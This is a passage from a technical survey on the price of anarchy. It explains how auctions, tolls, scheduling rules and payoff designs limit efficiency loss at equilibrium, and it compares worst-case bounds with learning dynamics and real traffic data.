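All the figures are exact, and all except those in the first-price row assume that bidders do not overbid on average. Budgets considerably worsen the first-price auction's ratio but leave two of the formats unchanged, so a ranking made without budgets does not carry over here either. Simultaneous all-pay auctions have a ratio of 3 with budgets, even for subadditive values, a wider class than XOS. For simultaneous first-price auctions with subadditive values and budgets, Kroll and colleagues prove an upper bound of 3, but the exact ratio could be as low as 2.19.

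A smoothness proof can fail because a bidder may not be able to afford the deviation it uses. Kroll and colleagues separate the bidders into two groups. Those whose average value at equilibrium already reaches their budget count for as much as they could in any outcome, so they cause no loss. The others play the usual deviation with a probability low enough to keep their average payment within budget, and otherwise stay out. This shrinks the payoff and the value to be matched in the same proportion, so the inequality still holds.

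### Second-price auctions and overbidding

In a second-price auction, the choice of equilibria matters more than the choice of games. Truthful bidding is always an equilibrium. The winner's bid does not affect the price, so bidding below one's value can only lose an item worth more than its price, and bidding above it can only win an item at a loss. When everyone bids truthfully, the bidder with the highest value wins, so the ratio is 1 for any number of bidders and any distribution of values.

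If the analyst also counts "bullying" equilibria, in which one bidder deters the others by overbidding, the ratio is infinite. When values are known, the first-price auction has no such equilibria, because a winner who overbids has to pay the bid.

Ruling out bids above one's value brings the ratio back to 1 for a single item with known values, but not for several items. Suppose two bidders each want only one of two items. Bidder 1 values A at 2 and B at 1, and bidder 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Bidder 1 bids 1 on B and nothing on A, while bidder 2 bids 1 on A and nothing on B. Each wins the item they value less, pays nothing, and has a payoff of 1. Switching to the other item would mean paying the other bidder's bid of 1, which also leaves a payoff of 1. Neither bidder gains by switching and neither overbids, yet welfare is 2 when 4 was possible. This ratio of 2 is the worst possible for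 simultaneous second-price auctions without overbidding, with or without budgets.

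## Choosing the mechanism with the smallest worst-case loss

Comparing two given rules, such as Kelly's mechanism and the Sanghavi–Hajek rule, leaves open whether some third rule beats both. A designer can instead treat the price of anarchy as a quantity to minimise and look for a mechanism c that attains

inf over c of PA(c).

The answer depends on which games count and on which rules the designer may use.

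### Delaying drivers to save time

In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou and colleagues look for the best way to raise road delays before anybody knows how much traffic will come. They call the quantity to minimise the engineered price of anarchy:

ePoA = max over r of Ĉ(r) / C_opt(r).

Here Ĉ(r) is the total delay at the worst equilibrium under the raised delays when traffic is r, and C_opt(r) is the smallest possible total under the original delays. The extra waiting counts as a loss, so the rule helps only if steering drivers saves more time than slowing them wastes. If the delays are not raised, the worst ratio for delays of the form ax + b is 4/3.

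On parallel roads, raising delays can help only if some delay jumps as traffic increases. If all delays are continuous, every road in use has the same delay at equilibrium. When a change makes drivers reroute, some road carries more traffic than before, and its new delay is at least what everyone used to wait. Every road in use now has this delay, so nobody waits less than before.

The simplest jump is the cap, an infinite delay above some level of traffic, which brings the price of anarchy down to 1 for delays x and 1. In general, let the delays be a₁x + b₁ and a₂y + b₂, with b₁ < b₂, and let R = a₁/a₂ measure how much faster delay grows with traffic on the first road than on the second. Without a cap, drivers start to use the second road when traffic reaches T = (b₂ − b₁)/a₁, while a planner would start to use it at T/2. The price of anarchy is then at most (4 + 4R)/(4 + 3R), which rises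 towards 4/3 as R grows. If the designer caps the first road at T/2, the bound is 1 + 1/R, which falls as R grows. Both bounds equal 5/4 at R = 4, so a designer who caps the first road only when R exceeds 4 keeps the price of anarchy at or below 5/4.

The cap does badly in heavy traffic because it leaves the first road nearly empty. A finite jump in delay avoids this. For example, with delays x and 1 + y/4, R = 4. The first road's delay can equal its traffic up to 0.85, then jump to 1.65 and stay there until its traffic reaches 1.65, after which delay equals traffic again. Once the first road carries 0.85, new drivers take the second road until its delay is also 1.65, at a total traffic of 3.45. New drivers then take the first road, and the jump has no effect once total traffic reaches 4.25.

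| Traffic r | Ratio with no change | Ratio with a cap of ½ | Ratio with the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1.157 | 1.010 | 1.157 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.016 | 1.098 |
| 2 | 1.091 | 1.051 | 1.001 |
| just above 3.45 | 1.040 | 1.088 | 1.152 |
| 10 | 1.007 | 1.162 | 1.007 |
| Worst case over all r | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.157 |

The jump causes some loss just above 3.45, where everybody waits 1.65, but it prevents a larger loss at r = 1.

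Christodoulou and colleagues tune the two thresholds to each pair of roads and reach an engineered price of anarchy of 1.192 for every pair. They prove that no rule can guarantee less than 1.191 if its delays never fall as traffic rises and an equilibrium always exists. The hard case is a pair of roads with R close to 2.1. A road authority could produce the jump with a speed limit that applies only when traffic passes a threshold.

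With more than two parallel roads, suitable caps still keep the ratio below 4/3, but the proven bound rises towards 4/3 as the number of roads grows. The proof depends on the roads being parallel, and the paper does not resolve the case of general networks.

### Payoffs from a linear program

When agents are programmed, such as vehicles that choose targets, the designer writes their payoffs and can search over them directly. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) turns this search into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

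A resource with value v yields v·w(j) to the system if j agents choose it, where w is known. The designer gives each of those agents a payoff of v·f(j). The mechanism is therefore a list of numbers f(1), …, f(n), where n is the largest possible number of agents. The designer doesn't know which resources there will be or which of them each agent can reach.

Compare an equilibrium with the optimum. For each resource, let a be the number of agents who choose it only at the equilibrium, b the number who choose it only at the optimum, and x the number who choose it at both. No agent gains by switching alone to their part of the optimum. Adding up these conditions over all agents gives

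Σ v·[a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the resources. The x agents drop out because they use the resource either way. Now suppose that f and a number μ satisfy

w(b + x) + a·f(a + x) − b·f(a + x + 1) ≤ μ·w(a + x)

for all whole numbers a, x and b that add up to between 1 and n, with w(0), f(0), w(n + 1) and f(n + 1) set to 0. Multiplying by v and adding over the resources shows that the optimal welfare is at most μ times the equilibrium welfare.

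The program minimises μ over f(1), …, f(n) subject to these inequalities and f(1) ≥ 1. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the minimum equals the smallest price of anarchy any such payoffs can achieve, and that 2n² + 1 of the inequalities are enough. For 100 agents, the program has 101 unknowns and 20,001 inequalities.

It is small enough to solve by hand for three agents and a coverage problem, in which a target is worth its full value as soon as one agent chooses it and further agents add nothing. Then w(1) = w(2) = w(3) = 1, and three of the inequalities decide the answer:

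- μ ≥ 1 + f(1) − f(2), from a = 1, x = 0, b = 1;
- μ ≥ 1 + 2f(2) − f(3), from a = 2, x = 0, b = 1;
- μ ≥ 1 + 2f(3), from a = 2, x = 1, b = 0.

With f(1) = 1, all three hold with equality at f(2) = 3/7, f(3) = 2/7 and μ = 11/7.

| Payoff rule | Alone | With one other | With two others | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for value the agent adds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Share the value equally | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
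| Linear program | 1 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 11/7 ≈ 1.57 |

A single game shows why no other list f does better. It has three agents and twelve targets, three of each kind below, and the agents' roles are rotated so that every agent is in the same position. Each agent chooses between their equilibrium targets and their optimal ones.

| Kind | Value of each | Who chooses it at the equilibrium | Who chooses it at the optimum |
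|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 | nobody | one agent |
| L | 4 | one agent | a different agent |
| M | 2 | two agents | the third agent |
| N | 1 | all three | one of them |

At the equilibrium, each agent has one L alone, two Ms that it shares with one other agent each, and all three Ns, for a payoff of 4f(1) + 4f(2) + 3f(3). An agent who switches gets a K alone, joins one other agent on an L, joins two others on an M and keeps one N. Its payoff is then 4f(1) + 4f(2) + 2f(3) + f(3), which is the same, so no agent gains by switching, whatever f is. The optimum covers targets worth 33 and the equilibrium covers targets worth 21, a ratio of 11/7.

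As the number of agents grows, the ratio for equal shares rises towards 2, while the ratio for the best payoffs, which begin 1, 0.418, 0.254, levels off at e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. Smoothness proofs would not have led to these payoffs. They apply only when the payoffs add up to no more than the welfare, and they never give a bound below 2 for coverage problems, so equal shares look optimal by that measure.

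### What each machine may know

In scheduling, the best achievable ratio depends on what the designer knows. On unrelated machines, each job has a separate processing time for each machine, so a machine that is fast for one job may be slow for another. Each player picks a machine and wants to finish early, and the social cost is the time at which the last job finishes.

Azar, Jain and Mirrokni compared two types of scheduling rule in 2008. A strongly local rule orders the jobs on a machine using only their processing times on that machine. A local rule may also use those jobs' processing times on other machines. Neither uses information about jobs that chose other machines.

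A small example shows how much the extra information helps. Job S takes 11 units of time on machine 1 and 2 on machine 2. Job L takes 12 and can run only on machine 1. Ten more jobs take 1 each and can run only on machine 2. A planner puts S on machine 2, and both machines finish at time 12.

Suppose each machine runs its shortest job first, which is a strongly local rule. On machine 2, S would wait for the ten small jobs and finish at 12. On machine 1 it would run before L and finish at 11, so it goes there, and L finishes at 23. The rule on machine 1 depends only on the jobs' lengths there, 11 and 12, so it can't take into account that S should run on machine 2.

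Azar and colleagues propose a local rule that runs jobs in increasing order of inefficiency, a job's time on this machine divided by its shortest time on any machine. On machine 1, S has an inefficiency of 5.5 and L has one of 1. S would now have to wait for L there and finish at 23, so it stays on machine 2, and the outcome is optimal.

For m machines, the price of anarchy of every strongly local ordering grows at least in proportion to m. The inefficiency rule's is at most about 2·log₂ m + 2, or 22 for 1,024 machines. The proof bounds the work that can remain at any time. Let a job's essential work be its shortest processing time, and let opt be the planner's finishing time. The total essential work is at most m·opt.

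1. Take a pure equilibrium and a time t that is a multiple of 2·opt. Look at the jobs still unfinished at t that the planner would run on machine i. Each would take at most opt there.
2. None of them gains by being on machine i instead of where it is, so the jobs ahead of it on machine i must last until at least t − opt.
3. Let e be the lowest inefficiency that any of these unfinished jobs has on machine i. Up to t − opt, machine i runs only jobs with inefficiency at most e. Between t − 2·opt and t − opt it therefore gets through at least opt/e of essential work.
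4. The unfinished jobs would together take at most opt on machine i, at an inefficiency of at least e, so their essential work is at most opt/e.

The total essential work that the machines did in the last 2·opt units of time is at least the essential work that remains. The remaining essential work therefore at least halves every 2·opt, and after log₂ m such periods it is at most opt. Any job still waiting could then finish within another 2·opt on its fastest machine.

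| What a machine may use | Best ratio for m machines |
|---|---|
| Its own jobs' times on this machine | grows like m |
| Its own jobs' times on all machines | grows like log m |
| Everything, including jobs on other machines | 1 |

The rules in the first two rows run each job without interruption. Caragiannis later reached a ratio of order log m / log log m by letting machines interrupt and delay jobs, and Abed and Huang proved that a broad class of such rules can't do better. Under the inefficiency rule, players who keep moving to their best machine may never settle. Azar and colleagues give another local rule under which they do settle, with a ratio of order log² m.

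### The same bids in two games

No payoff list avoids the loss in the game with twelve targets, because the same choices are an equilibrium under every list. Caragiannis and Voudouris use a related idea to bound the worst-case loss of every mechanism that divides a resource among users with budgets, whatever functions it uses for shares and payments. They take two games in which the mechanism receives the same input.

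In the first game, n users each value the resource at 1 per unit and have no budget limits. The mechanism has some equilibrium, with bids s and shares d₁, …, dₙ that add up to 1. Every way of dividing the whole resource has total value 1, so this equilibrium is optimal.

For the second game, pick the user with the smallest share, which is at most 1/n, and leave that user alone. Give every other user i a value of dᵢ + x for a share x, and a budget of dᵢ. The bids s are still an equilibrium:

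- Adding the constant dᵢ to a user's value doesn't change which bid is best.
- In the first game, user i paid no more than dᵢ, because bidding nothing and paying nothing was always possible. The payment is therefore within the new budget.
- The budget only takes options away from a user who was already content.

Liquid welfare caps each user's value at their budget. At this equilibrium, each user i counts for their share dᵢ, for a total of 1. Everyone except the user with the smallest share would count for dᵢ even if they received nothing. A planner would give the whole resource to the user with the smallest share, for a total of 1 + (1 − smallest share). The smallest share is at most 1/n, so this total is at least 2 − 1/n, and no mechanism can have a price of anarchy below 2 − 1/n.

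With two users in Kelly's mechanism, each user in the first game bids ¼ and gets a share of ½. In the second game, one user values a share x at ½ + x and has a budget of ½. Both users still bid ¼, so the liquid welfare is 1, while a planner could reach 1.5.

Budgets cause this barrier. Without them, several mechanisms have a price of anarchy of exactly 1. One, by Maheswaran and Başar, divides the resource in proportion to the bids, as Kelly's does, but changes the payment. A user who bids s when the others bid a total of C pays C·ln(1 + s/C) instead of s. As the user raises the bid, the share grows at the rate C/(s + C)² and the payment at the rate C/(s + C). At the best bid, the user's marginal value for the resource equals the payment rate divided by the share rate, which is s + C. This is the total of all bids, so it is the same for every user, and no transfer between users could raise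 welfare.

Kelly's mechanism has a ratio of 2 when users have budgets, which is almost the best possible for many users. For two users, the lower bound on any mechanism's ratio is 3/2, which leaves room to improve. Caragiannis and Voudouris construct a two-user rule with a ratio of 1.792 in which users still pay their bids, and prove that no such rule does better if its shares are concave in the bid. For bids of 1 and 3, it gives the lower bidder about 0.30 of the resource, compared with 0.25 under Kelly's mechanism and 0.17 under the Sanghavi–Hajek rule. A different payment rule lowers the ratio to at most 1.529.

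### Delays that treat everyone alike

The next limit holds even if the designer knows the game completely. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou and colleagues consider n players who travel through the same network. The designer may raise the delay on any link, but everyone on a link must face the same delay. The social cost is the highest cost to any player.

The network is a chain of n stages, each with two parallel links. The upper link is free unless all n players use it, in which case it costs each of them a. The lower link always costs a. A planner can send each player along the lower link in one stage, a different stage for each, so no player's total cost exceeds a.

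In every stage, some player must incur a delay of at least a, because either all players are on the upper link or someone is on the lower one. Raising delays can't change that. It also can't determine which player incurs the delay, because the delays don't distinguish between players. The stages are independent, so in some equilibrium the same player incurs the delay in every stage, for a total of at least n·a. The price of anarchy is therefore at least n for every mechanism of this type. A designer who could treat players differently by name would assign each player one stage in which to incur the delay.

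A ratio of n may sound poor, but the alternative can be worse. Without any mechanism, a network with only two players can have an arbitrarily large ratio. For series-parallel networks, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side, Christodoulou and colleagues match the lower bound. They take an optimal set of routes A* and make every link prohibitively expensive for more players than use it in A*. At an equilibrium A, no link then carries more players than in A*, so the potential function P satisfies P(A) ≤ P(A*). The highest cost of any player is never more than the potential, and the potential is never more than n times the highest cost. Hence

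cost(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(A*) ≤ n·cost(A*).

In other networks the same caps can fail, because a player may have no route left that avoids every overfull link.

### Auctions with few possible bids

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) establishes a limit for all simple auctions at once by treating an equilibrium as a proof. Proving a limit for each format separately would never end, since there are always more formats.

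Suppose two bidders compete for 20 items, which can be split into ten for the first bidder and ten for the second in 184,756 ways. Each bidder has a private list of splits and gets a value of 1 for any bundle that contains their half of a split on the list, and 0 otherwise. If the lists share a split, the best welfare is 2, because both bidders can get their half of it. If not, the best welfare is 1, because satisfying both bidders would require two disjoint halves, and these always come from the same split.

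If somebody who knows both lists wants to convince the bidders that they have no split in common, any proof they can both read needs a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of possible splits. That number grows exponentially with the number of items. The bound on proof length is a standard result in communication complexity, the study of how much information parties must exchange.

If an auction's price of anarchy were always below 2, it would provide a shorter proof, in which the person who knows the lists writes down an equilibrium and each bidder's expected value in it.

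1. Each bidder checks privately that their own strategy is a best response to the other's and that their own expected value is correct. This takes no communication, because a bidder knows their own valuation and can read the strategies.
2. If the values add up to at most 1, the optimum must be less than 2, so the lists have no split in common.

The proof is as long as the description of the equilibrium. A mixed strategy over many bids could take very long to write down, but there is always an approximate equilibrium with a short description, whose length depends on the logarithm of the number of available bids. If the auction offers few possible bids, no proof that short can exist, so the ratio can't always be below 2.

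"Few" actions can still be a very large number. If each bid is one of 100 amounts and bidders bid on 20 items separately, a bidder has 100²⁰ possible actions, and writing one down takes 40 digits. If the auction instead accepts a bid for every bundle of those items, each bidder submits over a million bids, and writing down an action takes about 2.1 million digits. The argument limits only auctions of the first kind, and those of the second kind can reach the optimum at equilibrium.

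With k bidders and arbitrary valuations, the same construction gives a lower bound of k on the price of anarchy of every simple auction, so none has a better worst-case guarantee than giving every item to the bidder who values the full set most. If each bidder also gets an extra 1 for any non-empty bundle, the valuations become subadditive, and the bidders have to distinguish a welfare of k + 1 from one of 2k. The ratio between these approaches 2 as k grows. Simultaneous first-price auctions have a price of anarchy of at most 2 for subadditive valuations, so no simple auction improves on their worst case.

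The question was still open for submodular values when Roughgarden wrote. Simultaneous first-price auctions had a ratio of 1.58, and the best lower bound for simple auctions was about 1.23. The theorem also covers only approximate equilibria, so an auction could have good exact equilibria and bad approximate ones, but Roughgarden argues that such a fragile guarantee would mean little.

### Taxes and hard problems

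Computation is an obstacle as well as communication. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, study taxes on congested resources. Each player's cost is the delay plus the tax, while the social cost counts only delays. The designer knows the whole game and can set taxes that depend on how many players use each resource. The only restriction is that the taxes must be computable in a reasonable time.

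Even a planner with full control over the players faces that restriction, because finding the best assignment is NP-hard. Paccagnan and Gairing find exactly how close to the optimum an efficient algorithm can come. If every resource has the delay function ℓ, and xℓ(x) is convex, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio below

ρ = sup over x of E[P·ℓ(P)] / (x·ℓ(x)),

unless P = NP. In the numerator, P is a random number with a Poisson distribution and mean x. This is roughly how many players land on a resource if many of them scatter at random and x are expected there. The denominator is the total delay if exactly x players use the resource. In the hard instances, players can either coordinate perfectly or end up as if they had scattered, and no efficient algorithm can reliably tell which instances allow the coordination.

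For ℓ(x) = x, the ratio is (x² + x)/x² = 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1.

| Delay with x players | ρ |
|---|---|
| x | 2 |
| x² | 5 |
| 1 + x | 1.5 |
| 10 + x | about 1.09 |

Taxes can be constructed whose price of anarchy is at most ρ plus an arbitrarily small amount. For affine delays, these taxes lower the price of anarchy from 5/2 to 2. The bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, which simple learning procedures reach quickly.

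This last fact means that the barrier for algorithms also applies to mechanisms. Suppose some other intervention, such as priorities or selective information, were easy to compute and had a smaller price of anarchy for the equilibria that learning reaches. Simulating the players would then be an efficient algorithm with a ratio below ρ, which is impossible unless P = NP.

Taxes can come close to this limit using little information. If the tax on each resource may depend only on that resource's own delay function, the best price of anarchy is 2.012 for affine delays instead of 2, and 5.101 for quadratic delays instead of 5. The textbook tax, which charges each player for the delay they impose on others, leads to the optimum when every player is negligible. But in these games, where players have noticeable size, its worst case is worse than with no tax.

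Chandan and colleagues find the same kind of limit for payoffs. Their result depends on the curvature c, which is 1 minus the ratio of the value the last agent adds at a resource to the value the first agent adds. The best payoffs guarantee a share of 1 − c/e of the optimal welfare, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. If the last agent adds half as much as the first, c is ½, the guarantee is about 82%, and the ratio of optimal to guaranteed welfare is about 1.23.

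### Designing with a forecast

A designer who knows nothing about demand has to prepare for every case, while one who knows it exactly can often enforce the optimum. In practice, the designer may have a forecast, based for instance on past traffic. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou and colleagues design rules that use a forecast and still limit the loss if it is wrong.

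Each road's delay is a polynomial of degree d with nonnegative coefficients. The optimum is already close to stable. When traffic consists of many small drivers, the planner compares routes by how much one more driver adds to the total delay, which is between 1 and d + 1 times the driver's own delay. So at the optimum, no driver's route takes more than d + 1 times as long as another they could take. A rule can make such an outcome a true equilibrium by raising a road's delay once its traffic exceeds the predicted amount.

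The designer sets a confidence parameter β between 1 and d + 1. Higher values move the predicted outcome closer to the optimum but need stronger deterrents, which do more harm if the traffic differs from the prediction. The table gives upper bounds on the ratio for d = 3 and many small drivers.

| β | Forecast exact, best equilibrium | Any demand, best equilibrium | Any demand, worst equilibrium |
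|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 256 |

The formulas for the columns are (d + 1)/β, β(d + 1) and the larger of d + 1 and β^(d+1). These bounds are simplified and can be loose. Without intervention, the price of anarchy on cubic roads never exceeds 1.896, so by these bounds intervening is worthwhile only when β is high. The first two formulas also hold for players of noticeable size, whose equilibria without intervention can be far worse.

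The guarantee under an exact forecast covers only the best equilibrium because, in general, requiring every equilibrium to be optimal when the forecast is right makes it impossible to bound the loss when the forecast is wrong. Parallel roads are an exception. For them, other recent work meets this stronger requirement with a ratio of at most d + 1 for any demand, and proves that no lower ratio is possible.

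Christodoulou and colleagues prove that, with many small drivers, a small forecast error can generally cause a large loss. For any rule that reaches the optimum when the forecast is exact, an arbitrarily small error brings the ratio, in the worst case, back to the price of anarchy of the roads without any intervention. For affine delays, the ratio jumps from 1 to 4/3. In the earlier example with two groups of drivers who can use each other's roads, an error of 1% had this effect, and so would an error of 0.001%.

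The collapse need not happen if all drivers share one origin and one destination. Suppose two roads have delays x and 1 + y, where x and y are the amounts of traffic on each, and the forecast is 2 units of traffic. A cap of 1.25 on the first road then enforces the optimum. If 2.02 units arrive instead, the extra drivers take the second road, and the total delay is within 0.01% of the best possible.

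## What the worst case over a family leaves out

A mechanism's price of anarchy depends only on the worst games in its family. For two roads with delays x and 1, the price of anarchy is 4/3 because selfish drivers cause that much loss at one level of traffic, and it would still be 4/3 if they caused no loss at any other level. A designer who relies on it may be guarding against an equilibrium that players would soon leave, or a game that rarely arises.

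### Equilibria that players have no reason to keep

In the three-player congestion game that reaches 5/2, every player at the bad equilibrium is indifferent between the long option and the short one. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in every congestion game that attains the price of anarchy of its family, each player is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice in the optimum. The theorem also covers games with tolls, provided that each resource's toll depends only on its own delay function and scales with it.

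Hill and colleagues measure how firmly players prefer a bad equilibrium by its stability margin S. This is the total extra cost players would bear if each switched alone to their part of the optimum, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. In the smoothness argument, the costs after switching add up to (1 + S) times the equilibrium cost, so the bound drops from λ/(1 − μ) to λ/(1 − μ + S). For affine delays, the bound is 2.5 if S is 0, 2.17 if S is 0.1 and 1.43 if S is 0.5. This formula comes from earlier work. The linear program of Hill and colleagues gives tighter bounds in some cases and also handles tolls. For cubic delays and eight players, the bound falls as S grows, both without tolls and under each of the three tolls they tried.

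They conclude that games with the worst possible loss need fine-tuning and are probably rare. That is true of the exact maximum, but a game can come close to it and still give players a reason to stay at the equilibrium. Suppose each h resource in the three-player game costs each of its users (1 − δ) times the number of users, while the g resources stay as they were.

| δ | Cost if all take the long option | Cost after switching alone | Optimal cost | Ratio | Long option is cheaper while the others' chances of going short add up to less than |
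|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

With δ = 0.1, each player would lose by switching, and the ratio is still 2.42. But as the last column shows, the short option is better for a player unless the others are almost certain to take the long one.

Piliouras and colleagues study what happens when players learn. In the original game, where δ is 0, suppose that each of your rivals takes the short option 10% of the time. The long option then costs you 5.1 and the short one 4.7, so you move towards the short one, and your rivals do the same. The potential function is 12 at the bad equilibrium, its highest value, and 6 at the optimum. Players who gradually shift towards lower-cost options lower the potential, so they can never reach the bad equilibrium if they all start with some chance of taking either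 option. In a four-player network that also reaches 5/2, the potential rises in some directions from the bad equilibrium and falls in others, so play can slow down near it before moving on to the optimum.

Some bad equilibria do attract learners, however. In another game from the same paper, two players each pick A or B. Each player's cost is 1 if player 1 picks B and player 2 picks A, 2 if they do the reverse, and 3 if they pick the same letter. The outcome where each has a cost of 2 is an equilibrium, because switching alone would raise a player's cost to 3. If the players start from random mixtures and gradually shift towards lower-cost options, they reach this equilibrium about 26% of the time. Their average cost is therefore about 1.26 times the optimum, compared with 2 times in the worst case.

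### Adding the same amount to every cost

Changing the units of cost does not affect the price of anarchy, but adding a constant does. Suppose two players each choose one of two machines, and a player's cost is 1 if they are alone on a machine and 2 if they share it. Social cost is the sum of the two costs. In the worst equilibrium, both toss a coin, so the expected social cost is 3. The optimum is 2, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. Adding 9 to each player's cost raises these social costs to 21 and 20, which lowers the price of anarchy to 1.05, although the equilibria and the expected loss of 1 are unchanged.

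| Cost alone | Cost when sharing | Expected cost with coin tosses | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 51 |

In every row, a player saves 1 by being alone, so the players face the same decision and learn in the same way. The ratio can still be as large as we like.

Piliouras and colleagues use a similar family to show that the 5/2 bound depends on the convention that affine delays ax + b have no negative a or b. In the third row the delay is x − 0.9, which is positive for one user or two, but b is negative. If such delays are allowed, the price of anarchy of affine congestion games is unbounded. Such delays are plausible. For example, if a machine needs one second per task and one second to cool down between tasks, x tasks take 2x − 1 seconds. Curves fitted to traffic data also often have negative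 coefficients.

Averaging over starting points does not solve the problem. If we subtract 0.9 from every cost in the game with letters, players still reach the bad equilibrium 26% of the time, but their average cost rises from 1.26 times the optimum to 3.6 times.

I would not give up the ratio because of this, but it does need a meaningful zero as well as a common unit.

Travel time has a natural zero, so a trip that grows from 0.1 minutes to 1.1 takes eleven times as long. For an inconvenience score, which has no natural zero, the absolute loss is a safer measure than the ratio. That loss is 0.5 per player in every row of the table. A comparison of two mechanisms also has to include the same fixed costs for both.

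### How far the bound for learners reaches

A smoothness bound covers all play without regret, whether or not players reach the worst equilibrium. No-regret learners who avoid the bad equilibrium of the three-player game therefore have an average cost of at most 5/2 times the optimum. The bound still holds in such games, although the instability results show that it is a poor forecast for them.

Having no regret is a lenient condition, though. Suppose two players each choose one of two roads, where the delay equals the number of users, and each can add a pointless detour that takes another 0.4. In every round the players take different roads, each road half the time, and both add the detour, so each has a delay of 1.4. A player who always took the same road without the detour would share it with the other player half the time, for an average delay of 1.5. So neither player has any regret,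 although both could save 0.4 in every round by skipping the detour. Piliouras and colleagues construct learning algorithms that settle into play of this kind, which few people would call sensible even though the loss is well within the 5/2 bound.

Play can even be chaotic and still satisfy the condition. The same paper describes a game with six players, each with two strategies, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different play, yet regret shrinks to zero as fast as in any well-behaved case. A smoothness bound would limit the average loss in that game.

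The bound stops applying when players react so strongly that they fail to avoid regret. Suppose many small drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals the share of drivers on it. At equilibrium they split evenly, which is optimal. Now suppose the drivers adjust every day: each road's share is multiplied by e^(−a·delay), where a measures how strongly they react to yesterday's delays, and the shares are then rescaled to sum to one. If a is below 4, the shares settle at one half. Above 4, the drivers overshoot, and the busier road alternates from day to day.

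| Strength of reaction a | Shares on the two roads | Average total delay relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 50% and 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 14.5% and 85.5%, swapping daily | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.7% and 99.3%, swapping daily | 1.97 |

The price of anarchy for linear delays is 4/3, so these drivers do worse, relative to the optimum, than at any equilibrium of any network in the family. They also have high regret: with a = 10, the average driver has a delay of about 0.99, while a driver who never changed roads would average 0.5. If the delay is the pth power of the share, the loss approaches a factor of 2ᵖ as a grows. When p = 4, that factor is 16, while the price of anarchy is 2.15.

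Smaller reactions would fix this, but drivers would have to know how small. Piliouras and colleagues calculate that with m routes, delays of degree p and a standard schedule of shrinking steps, the number of days before the no-regret guarantee becomes meaningful grows at least as fast as m²ᵖ. For ten routes and fourth powers, this is on the order of 100 million days. A designer should therefore look for evidence on whether the players' reactions are small enough.

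### Losses on real roads

The worst case may also be rare. Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled Boston's principal roads as 246 one-way links between 88 junctions, with delays that rise with the tenth power of traffic. They calculated the equilibrium and the optimum for trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common at many volumes of traffic, and also studied London and New York. Cominetti and colleagues report that in all three cities the ratio is 1 in light traffic, goes up and down at intermediate volumes, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic.

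The two roads with delays x and 1 behave the same way. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that for polynomial delays the ratio approaches 1 on every network in both very light and very heavy traffic. For some other delay functions it does not, even on three links.

A ratio of 1 in heavy traffic may only mean that the jam is so bad that even a planner could not relieve it. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) therefore compares real trips with trips on empty roads. It uses data from 15,875 students in Singapore who carried sensors for up to four days, and reconstructs their morning trips to school from positions logged every 13 seconds. It then divides the recorded times by the times that Google's route planner gave for the same trips without congestion or waiting. No planner can do better than these congestion-free times, so the result is an upper bound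 on the ratio to the optimum.

| Students | Recorded time relative to uncongested time |
|---|---|
| Public transport | 1.18 |
| Car | 1.86 |
| All | 1.34 |

Monnot and colleagues compare the overall figure of 1.34 with 2.15, the price of anarchy for the fourth-power delays that engineers often use for roads. The figure for cars, 1.86, is the fairer comparison, and it is much closer to 2.15. Public transport trips dominate the overall average because they make up about three quarters of the uncongested travel time in the sample. But 1.86 counts all congestion as a loss, including what a planner could not have avoided, so the true ratio for cars may be far lower.

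About 94% of the students who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route every day, unlike the drivers in the example above, who swapped roads. But the students were not exactly at an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students from the same neighbourhood who left for the same school at about the same time and by the same means. Those who were not the fastest in their group took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Students are also not typical commuters, and few of the schools are in the city centre.

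Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used traffic data from Eastern Massachusetts to estimate how many people travel between each pair of places and how delays depend on traffic. They then computed the equilibrium and the optimum. Monnot and colleagues report that the estimates average about 1.5. This method estimates the ratio directly, but the result depends on the fitted model.

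Data can also show which games to leave out of the family. In the standard worst case, with delays x and 1, the second road takes infinitely many times as long as the first when both are empty. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (*Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, 2020) found that close to 80% of commuters in the Singapore data only consider routes that would take at most twice as long as the quickest one on empty roads. If every driver behaves like this, the worst pair of roads with affine delays has delays 1 + x and 2. With one unit of traffic, everyone takes the first road, for a total of 2. A planner would split the traffic evenly, for a total of 1.75, so the ratio is 8/7.

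| Delays | All routes | Routes up to twice the shortest, any network | Routes up to twice the shortest, separate roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1.333 | 1.207 | 1.143 |
| Up to the fourth power | 2.151 | 1.699 | 1.365 |

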